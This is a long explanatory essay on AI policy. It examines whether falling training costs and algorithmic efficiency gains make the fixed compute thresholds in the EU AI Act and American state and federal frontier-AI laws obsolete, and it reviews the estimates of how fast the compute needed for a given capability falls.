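# Do falling AI costs make compute thresholds obsolete?

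## What a compute threshold is and which laws use one

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in an AI law. If a company uses more operations than that to train an AI model, the model or the company becomes subject to legal duties that do not apply to smaller projects. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations. California and New York use 10^26, ten times as many. Lawmakers adopted these numbers from 2023 onwards, while the cost of building and running AI models was falling fast. Critics argue that a fixed number cannot keep its meaning as costs fall. Defenders answer, among other things, that critics expect more of the number than lawmakers do.

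### Training, inference and the counting of operations

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern, called the architecture. Training sets the parameters' values. To train a language model, a computer uses the current parameters to predict the next fragment of a word in a text, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Developers call this first stage pretraining. They may then fine-tune the model on examples of a particular task, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Running the trained model to answer people's questions is called inference.

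Computers train AI models by adding and multiplying numbers. Each addition or multiplication is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, because the numbers usually have a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

Pistillo and colleagues explain in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, that inference for a single question takes far fewer operations than a training run, but a system with hundreds of millions of users can in time use several orders of magnitude more operations for inference than for training. The thresholds in the laws below count training operations.

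A total number of operations is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed at which a chip can calculate. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second is like the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, which carries out about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed. At the same speed, 10,000 such chips would need a little over five weeks to reach the European threshold and about a year to reach the American one. In practice they would take somewhat longer, since chips rarely sustain their rated speed. The abbreviation "FLOPs" adds to the confusion, because some writers use it for the plural and others for the rate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS,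 defines it as operations per second but uses it for totals.

A developer can calculate the total by multiplying chips by time, or estimate it from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, both of which it chooses before training starts. For the standard type of language model, a common approximation is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each text fragment in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion text fragments would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the European threshold.

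### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The main appeal of a compute threshold is that training compute correlates with ability. Researchers have found that when developers increase compute, along with data and parameters, the model's loss (its rate of error in prediction) falls along a smooth curve, a pattern they call a scaling law. Practical skills improve less smoothly. Pistillo and colleagues cite the development of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Small versions scored near zero on an arithmetic test, and scores rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, since a test that credits only fully correct answers will show a jump where a finer measure would show steady progress. Pistillo and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters, because a nearly correct sum is still wrong.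 Either way, someone who knows a model's training compute can make a fair guess at its general ability but a much poorer one at its particular skills.

Ability is in turn only a rough guide to danger. Heim and Koessler argue that many skills, such as finding weaknesses in software, help attackers as well as defenders, and that more able models attract more users who depend on them more heavily, so a failure does more damage. They accept that the link between compute and danger is loose, and that some high-compute models will prove harmless while some low-compute models will prove harmful.

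Compute is an imprecise measure, but its early availability partly makes up for this. Tests for dangerous skills require a trained model, and users can't be counted until a product is on the market. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, so a law can apply while the model is still in training. California's SB 53, for example, defines a developer to include anyone who has begun training a model and intends to exceed the threshold. After training, companies that rent out computing capacity can confirm the figure without seeing the customer's data or methods, because they know how many chips the customer used and for how long.

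The industry has no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler do not think this matters much, because the compute used in the largest pretraining runs has been growing about fourfold a year, which far outweighs small differences in method. Their argument works well for sorting models by order of magnitude, but when a company's model is close to the threshold, the rule on which stages of training count can decide whether the law applies.

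Compute thresholds are also harder to evade than many regulatory measures. A developer who uses fewer operations to stay under the threshold will end up with a weaker model, which is less of a concern to the regulator, unless the architecture or training algorithm also changes. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, but they describe this as gradual technical progress and distinguish it from active circumvention. Much of the dispute over thresholds is about how gradual that progress is.

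The last consideration, and perhaps the most useful politically, was cost. Training a leading model takes specialised chips and many millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities, individual researchers and most start-ups without a special exemption. Pistillo and colleagues list this among the main advantages of a compute threshold, and a version of this argument recurs in nearly every American bill.

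### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds use them to pick out models for closer examination, and do not claim that a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is dangerous while one trained with 0.9 × 10^26 is safe. Heim and Koessler call the threshold an initial filter that should show regulators which models might cause large-scale harm and make companies spend enough on understanding those risks. They think that examination, above all tests of what the model can do, should determine what a company must then do to reduce the risk. They would allow precautionary safeguards at the threshold, provided that a company can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues also treat the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, and say it needs a mechanism for updating.

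A compute threshold works like a medical screening test, which is cheap and rough, and doctors accept some false alarms because a better test follows. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the company writes a report and runs some unnecessary tests, but if it misses a dangerous one, the closer examination never happens. Heim and Koessler partly address such misses by arguing that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all, so that other laws would cover a small model built for a hazardous purpose. But that does little for a general-purpose model that becomes highly capable with few operations.

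A threshold can therefore be crude without being obsolete. It becomes obsolete as a filter when the models that most need examination regularly fall below it, or when it catches so many ordinary models that nobody can examine them properly. Using a threshold as a first check is also defensible only if the duties it triggers are fairly light, because the more a law requires based on compute alone, the greater the burden on developers whose models are wrongly flagged.

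### The laws and bills

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the first legal instrument to use a compute threshold, which it set at 10^26 operations in total. A separate reporting rule in the order, for large computing clusters, set its limit in operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS finds that 10^26 remains the reference point for most American state bills. It also finds that the number served as a benchmark for European negotiators, who were drafting their own rules around the time the order was issued.

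The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company may try to rebut this presumption by showing that its model does not pose such a risk. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Lighter duties, on technical documentation and copyright, start at about 10^23 operations.

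California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning such a model with more than 3 × 10^25 further operations would have created a new covered model. Of all these texts, it went furthest beyond using the threshold as a filter, since it required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and also applied to auditors and operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

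Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and drops the cost floor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill became law, describes two sets of requirements. Every developer over the threshold must publish a basic transparency report for each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. CSIS describes SB 53 as applying only to the higher-revenue companies, which overlooks the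 requirements that apply to every developer over the threshold.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. An earlier version had the same compute line and cost floor as SB 1047, plus a category with a much lower cost floor for distilled models, meaning those trained on the outputs of a stronger model. The final text drops the cost floor and the distillation rule and uses California's criterion. CSIS suggests that legislators saw how easily developers could avoid a rule about distillation by using another technique to make a small, powerful model.

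Illinois followed in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, published that June, reported the passage of the state's frontier safety bill, SB 315. CSIS describes the bill as similar in structure to the California and New York laws. The main difference is that Illinois requires evaluation by an outside party, which California and New York both considered but removed.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It would bar states from imposing their own obligations in the areas it covers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets. The threshold is again 10^26 operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count,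 and would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. Obligations above the threshold would depend on a company's revenue and AI spending. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents this as relief for smaller innovators. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracking page, showed the bill still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

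| Law or bill | Status | Training operations | Main duties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Issued October 2023; revoked January 2025 | 10^26 | Notify the government of training; report on the security of the model's parameters; share the results of safety tests | Heim and Koessler |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force since August 2024; duties for these models since August 2025 | 10^25 (rebuttable presumption) | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; ensure cybersecurity | Heim and Koessler |
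| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26, plus training cost over $100 million | Safety protocol; capacity for full shutdown; incident reports within 72 hours | CSIS |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | All developers over the line: transparency report; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Revenue over $500 million: published risk framework and summaries of risk assessments | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
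| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | 10^26, with California's revenue test | Published safety protocol; incident reports within 72 hours | CSIS |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed 2026; a state statute by July 2026 | Similar in structure to SB 53 | Published safety protocol; compulsory outside evaluation; incident reports on California's timetable | CSIS |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026; in House committee in September | 10^26 | All developers over the line: transparency and incident reports. Large: risk framework, annual independent audit, registration. Very large: continuing assessment by a licensed verification body | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |

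Apart from SB 1047, these texts fit the filter idea reasonably well. A company that crosses the threshold has to describe, test and report, and harsher measures require more than crossing it. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model, but only after a finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Heim and Koessler similarly judged in 2024 that the executive order and the EU act mostly used compute in the way they recommend.

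California, New York and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all kept the threshold of 10^26 operations set in October 2023. Yet the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, and better algorithms had been producing more capable models from the same compute.

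## The argument that falling costs make fixed thresholds obsolete

Critics of fixed numbers build their case on that mismatch. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A compute threshold stands for a level of ability. Lawmakers choose the number because they want someone to examine models that can do roughly what that much training buys.
2. The compute needed to reach that level of ability falls every year, as developers find better algorithms and better data.
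3. The number in the law stays the same.
4. Therefore developers will in time reach that ability with fewer operations than the number, and the threshold will stop picking out the models lawmakers wrote it for.

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. A model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, the month of President Biden's executive order, would need 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, which is below even the European threshold. A model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2026 would be as able as one trained with 2.7 × 10^27 in October 2023. If a legal threshold stays fixed, the level of ability at which the law begins to apply therefore rises over time.

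The third premise is true of any fixed threshold by definition, and the second is a matter of measurement. The first is the weak one, because lawmakers never said which ability they had in mind. Hooker (2024) complained in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no policy using a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations explained why it chose that number. When she wrote, no model in use met the American threshold, and she expected only a handful to meet the European one. She concluded that the thresholds were precautionary and aimed at abilities nobody had yet seen. The European Commission gave a similar reason for its threshold. According to *Beyond FLOPs*, a 2026 article by the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the Commission said that the abilities of models above it are "not yet well enough understood".

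How a compute threshold becomes obsolete depends on what it is meant to identify. If it is meant to identify models with a particular ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, it becomes obsolete when that ability takes less compute to reach. If it is meant to identify the leading models of the day, whatever they can do, it becomes obsolete when leading models are trained with more compute. Critics often make both complaints together, although the first is a reason to lower the threshold and the second is a reason to raise it.

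### Dangerous models below the number, ordinary models above it

"Falling costs" covers two separate developments, and each makes fixed thresholds fail in a different way. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models them separately. A developer's investment i buys b = f_h(i) operations, at a rate that depends on the price and speed of chips. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), at a rate that depends on the algorithms. Both rates improve over time, so the same investment buys more and more performance.

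A compute threshold fixes the number of operations used in training, but not their price or the performance they produce. When chips get cheaper, 10^26 operations cost less, so more companies can afford to cross the threshold, and it begins to cover ordinary models. When algorithms improve, a developer can reach the performance that once required 10^26 operations while staying below the threshold.

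Growing budgets also push more models above the thresholds. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, estimates that the training compute of leading systems grew 350-million-fold over 13 years. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Hooker found an early case in biology, where Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By mid-2024, the protein model xTrimoPGLM had exceeded that threshold by a factor of six, and many others were within a factor of ten of it. She saw no sign that these models were riskier than earlier ones.

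New architectures provide examples of the opposite failure. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard language models after training on less than a sixth as much text. A developer who gets the same skill from a sixth of the text needs roughly a sixth of the operations.

Lowering the threshold to cover capable models below it would also cover more ordinary models, and raising it to exempt ordinary models would also exempt more capable ones. Since both problems are developing at once, no single number can solve them, however often a regulator revises it.

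The complaint about the growing number of covered models is the weaker of the two. A model that is ordinary in 2026 may still be far more capable than any model lawmakers had seen in 2023. If they had good reason to examine a model trained with 10^26 operations then, they have at least as much reason to examine one now, no matter how many rivals can do the same things. The growing number is a problem if experience has shown that level of ability to be harmless, or if the regulator has too few staff to read what companies submit.

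### Three critics with different reasons

Dean Ball argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an April 2024 essay in his AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, that compute is a poor counterpart to bank capital because it is a cost. American banking law sorts banks by the capital they hold, and although this causes distortions, banks generally want to grow. AI companies want to spend less on compute for a given result even without regulation, and a legal threshold gives them another reason to do so. The law therefore relies on a quantity that every company it covers is trying to reduce. As evidence, Ball cited an openly available model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year after GPT-4's release, with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

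Ball then described two options for a regulator. If it raises the threshold as the leading models grow, only the largest American companies remain covered. Those companies test their models anyway, and smaller ones will soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If it keeps the threshold at 10^26, much of the industry eventually comes under government oversight, which he thought was not justified when advanced AI had done so little visible harm.

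He returned to the subject that autumn in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, where he noticed that the $100 million cost floor in SB 1047 acts as a moving threshold, because $100 million buys more operations as chips get cheaper. In the formal model, a cost floor fixes i, whereas a compute threshold fixes b. The cost floor keeps ordinary models out of the law, but it also makes it easier for efficient, capable models to escape regulation.

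Ball also thought SB 1047 was going out of date before the governor had decided on it. OpenAI had just released its o1 models, which it trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They did better the more computing they used on each answer. Ball judged that neither of the two released versions, o1-preview and o1-mini, would have counted as a covered model. He still accepted thresholds as a fair description of what the four largest companies would train over the next couple of years.

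Hooker's objection is about prediction more than incentives. She headed the research arm of Cohere, which trains language models and so had a stake in where governments set thresholds. Cohere also based its policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on her essay. She argues that fixed limits work well for measures like blood alcohol or birth weight, whose distributions hardly change from year to year, but that the relation between compute and performance changes quickly and in ways researchers have struggled to predict. Scaling laws are a poor guide to particular skills, and a new architecture can upset even the trends they do predict, as convolutional networks (the design behind the breakthrough in image recognition) did in 2012. She therefore doubts that anyone could set a threshold correctly even on the day it was enacted.

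Her main evidence is the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Over two years, the average of the best daily scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77%. She also observes that Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model from Cohere, easily beats the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

These comparisons measure models by parameters, while the legal thresholds are set in operations. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token of training text, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as much text uses as many operations as a 176-billion-parameter one. Ball's comparison of GPT-4 with Cohere's model has the same weakness. The leaderboard results also don't involve models near a legal threshold. A 13-billion-parameter model would need about 130 trillion tokens to reach even the European threshold of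 10^25 operations. The results are good evidence that small models were improving fast, but in 2024 the claim that dangerous ones would be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations was still a forecast.

Hooker also argues that thresholds on training compute miss improvements made to a finished model. Developers can let the model reason in steps, have it produce several answers and keep the best, or connect it to a search engine. None of these techniques adds to the training compute, but she cites an estimate that some of them bring five- to twentyfold gains.

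In his veto message, Governor Newsom (2024) gave a different reason, warning that SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security". His objection that small, specialised models can also be dangerous would hold even if algorithms never improved. For example, Pilz and colleagues note in a footnote that the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and that similar tools could matter a great deal to someone designing a biological weapon. Newsom was disputing the first premise, that compute tracks what lawmakers should worry about. He touches on falling costs only when he says that any framework must "keep pace with the technology itself".

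Newsom's point that small models may also be dangerous is an odd reason to veto SB 1047, because a legislature could add them to the bill. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, which suggests that he preferred rules about use. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that such rules come too late, because nobody can enforce them on users, let alone on the systems themselves.

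### The reply: leaders reach new abilities first

The premises are about abilities AI already has. Pilz and colleagues studied how the same efficiency gains affect new abilities, and found two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields more performance over time, which benefits whoever invests the most.

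They illustrate this with three developers, a large company at the frontier, a mid-sized company and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with a certain ability, X. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches X first, then the mid-sized company, and eventually the individual. By then the large company has developed abilities that the others lack. Their real example is GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, which showed skills in mathematics and coding that no earlier model had.

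If X is dangerous, the large company is likely to encounter it first, so oversight of the largest training runs gives society a warning before X spreads. Pilz and colleagues call the time between discovery and spread the critical period. They want governments to use it to learn from the leading companies what to expect and to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or using the strongest models to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do.

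Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, turns this into a procedure. It proposes setting the threshold between the compute used for the current generation of leading models and the amount expected for the next, testing every model above it for dangerous abilities, and raising it if the tests find none. Without a filter like this, the article argues, regulators would have to demand costly tests of every new model, which would hurt start-ups most. This reply accepts the critics' conclusion about old abilities but uses the threshold to mark where unknown abilities will first appear.

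To do that job, a threshold has to stay near the frontier. The reply therefore supports a threshold that is updated regularly, and gives much less support to the threshold of 10^26 operations that American lawmakers have kept since 2023.

### How much warning a threshold gives

Pilz and colleagues say that oversight of large investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time" but do not estimate how long. A rough calculation is possible. Suppose the first model with a dangerous ability took C operations to train, the threshold is T, and the compute needed for this ability falls by a factor of k each year. Other developers can then match the model without crossing the threshold after log(C/T) ÷ log(k) years. With a threshold of 10^26 operations and a threefold yearly fall, this takes about two years if the first model used 10^27 operations, and between four and five months if it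 used 1.5 × 10^26. With a sixfold yearly fall, the two periods shrink to about fifteen months and under three months.

The amount of warning depends mostly on how far the first dangerous model's training compute exceeds the threshold. The calculation gives the time until a well-funded company can train a comparable model below the threshold and so avoid the legal duties. Individuals and small groups would need longer, because they are still far from being able to afford a run just under 10^26 operations.

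Actual cases suggest the intervals are short. Ball noted that within 18 months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks, although a benchmark tests only part of what a model can do. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable reasoning model, in January 2025. DeepSeek published the parameters of R1 and of six smaller models distilled from it, so others could have its abilities without training a model themselves. If a leading developer publishes its model's parameters, there is no warning period before others have the model's abilities.

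Even then, abilities do not reach everyone at once. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on open releases, describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026 and whose parameters it released eleven days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so what a small hospital or a national laboratory can run depends on the memory and chips it has and on whether smaller versions of the model exist.

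A more serious weakness of the reply is that, in its simplest form, it assumes all developers share the same algorithms, so the biggest spender gets the best model. Pilz and colleagues later drop this assumption. They observe that leading companies increasingly keep their advances secret, and they expect this to widen the leaders' advantage. It probably does, but it also means that a leader can reach a new ability with fewer operations than anyone else would need, possibly fewer than the threshold. The danger would still appear first at a leading company, but in a model the law does not cover.

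In December 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stated that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) argued that if frontier models need so little compute, clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous ones. This would weaken proposals that let companies publish their algorithms while governments monitor every large computing cluster. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more. If he is right, the newest abilities may still be appearing above a threshold of 10^26, though not far enough above it to keep the threshold useful for long.

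Warning helps less when an ability favours attackers. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a good protein model that cannot easily be used to find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. They think governments may have to restrict the spread of the ability itself in such cases.

### Opposite policies from the same premises

The argument alone does not determine what a legislature should do. Ball concluded that governments should "ditch" compute thresholds as a trigger for regulating models. He would keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs and otherwise rely on existing law, voluntary technical standards and better safety testing. He sees cheap, capable AI as a sign that the state cannot control who builds what and should prepare for the results.

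Anthropic accepts the same premises and wants a lower threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own may miss strong models, and that Anthropic has since June 2026 proposed 10^25 for large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Since the proposal covers only large developers, the lower threshold would not bring in small companies whose models exceed 10^25.

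David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a cutoff of 10^25 operations on 30 November 2026. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports him saying that it was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, and that it could burden smaller developers and help better-funded laboratories. Sacks compares the cutoff with the largest training runs, while McCandlish compares it with what a model can do. Their factual claims can both be true, since one laboratory may use 10^27 operations where another needs fewer than 10^26.

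A third group would change what the law measures. Hooker proposes that regulators examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked on an index that combines compute with other measures. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, see promise in effective compute, which multiplies the number of operations by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. That would address capable models that fall below the current threshold, but a fixed number of effective operations would cover ordinary models even sooner than a fixed number of real ones. Regulators would also need to know each company's efficiency, which leading developers have stopped publishing. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise compute as a measure but still want a clear numerical rule, because they think a test with several qualitative parts would leave developers too unsure whether the law applied to them.

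## How fast the training compute for a given capability falls

How long a fixed compute threshold stays useful depends largely on how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. The published evidence supports a threefold yearly fall about as well as a sixfold one, and after three years the two rates imply compute requirements that differ by a factor of eight.

Researchers describe the fall in terms of algorithmic efficiency, the amount of ability a developer gets from each training operation. Developers raise it with better architectures, better training procedures and better data. To compare models from different years, researchers combine efficiency with the number of operations:

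effective compute = training operations × gain in efficiency since a base year

The efficiency gain is the number of operations needed to reach a given performance in the base year, divided by the number needed now. Suppose efficiency has risen sixfold since 2024. A model trained now with 2 × 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26, so it should be about as capable as a 2024 model trained with that many operations. Under the American laws, its compute still counts as 2 × 10^25, well below the threshold.

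### Comparing models at the same level of performance

In the simplest case, researchers measure the gain by comparing the first model to reach a given level of performance on a fixed test with a later model that reached the same level using fewer training operations. They divide the first model's operation count by the later model's, then express the result as a constant yearly factor over the time between the two.

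*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Hernandez and Brown, who rebuilt a series of openly available image classifiers. They found that by 2019, training a classifier to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, took 44 times fewer operations. The compute required fell about 1.7-fold a year.

Language models are harder to compare. Two models rarely get exactly the same score, and developers tend to use more compute and improve their methods at the same time, so a newer model's better score has two causes. To separate them, a researcher has to estimate how well the old methods would have done with the extra compute. The two best-known estimates, both from the research group Epoch AI, do this by fitting curves to many models at once.

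### Threefold a year, then sixfold

The 2024 study starts from a scaling law that relates a model's loss, L, to its number of parameters, N, and the amount of training text, D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate. More parameters (N) or more text (D) lower the loss, with diminishing returns. To account for better methods, they replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage each year, as though one parameter in 2023 lowered the loss as much as several in 2015. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. If each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8.

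Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of English. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and tested each on models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Pooling their ten best versions gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. The short end of that interval would mean a 256-fold fall every year, so the data constrain the rate only loosely.

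The estimate covers only pretraining, not fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or techniques applied to a finished model. When a model needs less data, the method cannot show whether the data were cleaner or the model learned more from each sentence, so the estimate also counts better text as better algorithms.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale of ability. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the leading models score near 100%, so no single test can compare models over a long period. The scale assumes that scores on a test follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, reaching 50% when a model's ability equals the test's difficulty. It can compare two models even if they never took the same test, through tests that each shares with other models.

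They then related ability to compute:

ability = s × ln(training operations) + b

Here s is how much ability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of s comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation has four sizes trained by the same recipe, so differences within it come from compute alone. The average s was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's ability. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 in 2025.

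Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, as many operations to get the same rise from compute alone, which is where the figure of sixfold a year comes from.

The weak point in the calculation is s, because the calculation divides by s and then takes an exponential. The first two Llama generations imply yearly falls of about fivefold and fourfold, and the third implies twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. The researchers are suspicious of the third generation's result but found no good reason to drop it. Without it, the central estimate would be between fourfold and fivefold. For the most efficient models at each date, rather than the most able ones, they estimated a ninefold yearly fall, with a range of 3 to 40.

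Part of the difference between the two studies comes from what they measure. Using reinforcement learning to make a model better at mathematics raises its scores on mathematics tests but doesn't lower its loss on Wikipedia. The 2025 estimate is closer to what regulators need to know, since they care about the finished model. But it is less certain, and its tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning and cover only part of the work people use AI for.

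### Gains that appear only in large runs

Extrapolating the first study's rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that they had not directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data, and that some innovations might do little for small models. They saw no compelling evidence that an extremely small model built with every modern technique could match a very large one.

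Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that warning by trying to account for the total innovation by innovation. In small models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, they changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), saved a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7. Adding generous estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into fragments, and "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each fragment, brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

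Most of the missing gain turned out to depend on scale. Before the transformer, most language models used a design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, which a small model can reach, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The MIT team extended the curves for both designs to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which it takes as a typical budget for 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gap. The gain from a second change also grows with scale. In 2022, researchers learned to increase training text in step with model size, where earlier practice had favoured larger models, and the team credits this with a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. The team estimates that the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and that these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

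These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The curves start at around 10^16 operations, a millionth of the 2023 budget and a ten-billionth of the American threshold. The LSTM is also an old design that few people have tried to scale up, and the team acknowledges that careful tuning might narrow the gap. The study ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. It cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that reasoning gives a gain equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute, though users then pay more to run the model.

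The contribution of data to this fall is the least settled. The MIT team did not test datasets, and judged the published estimates of about threefold too uncertain to include in its total. One group claimed a tenfold gain from a single improved dataset, while most of the older web datasets it compared were within a factor of three of one another. Gundlach and colleagues allow that newer datasets may matter more, and cite a September 2026 podcast by Patel and Han titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If data is now the main source of gains, architecture-based estimates will be too low for recent years.

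The MIT results mean that published efficiency rates overstate what small developers can achieve by training their own models. The team found that ten years of better algorithms might have brought only a twentyfold gain at 10^16 operations. A company with a budget thousands of times larger got far more from the same published ideas. A university group or start-up can still avoid repeating the large run by copying a stronger model through distillation or starting from parameters that another company has released.

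### Which way to measure for a legal threshold

If gains depend on scale, the measured gain also depends on the direction of the comparison. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how he thinks AI companies calculate their yearly gain. A company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and the next with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It estimates from its 2025 scaling curve that the old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model. The gain is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

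Davidson wants to know how fast AI could improve with a fixed supply of chips, so he prefers to measure the gain by training with the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. In his example, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, so the gain shrinks to a factor of 2.5.

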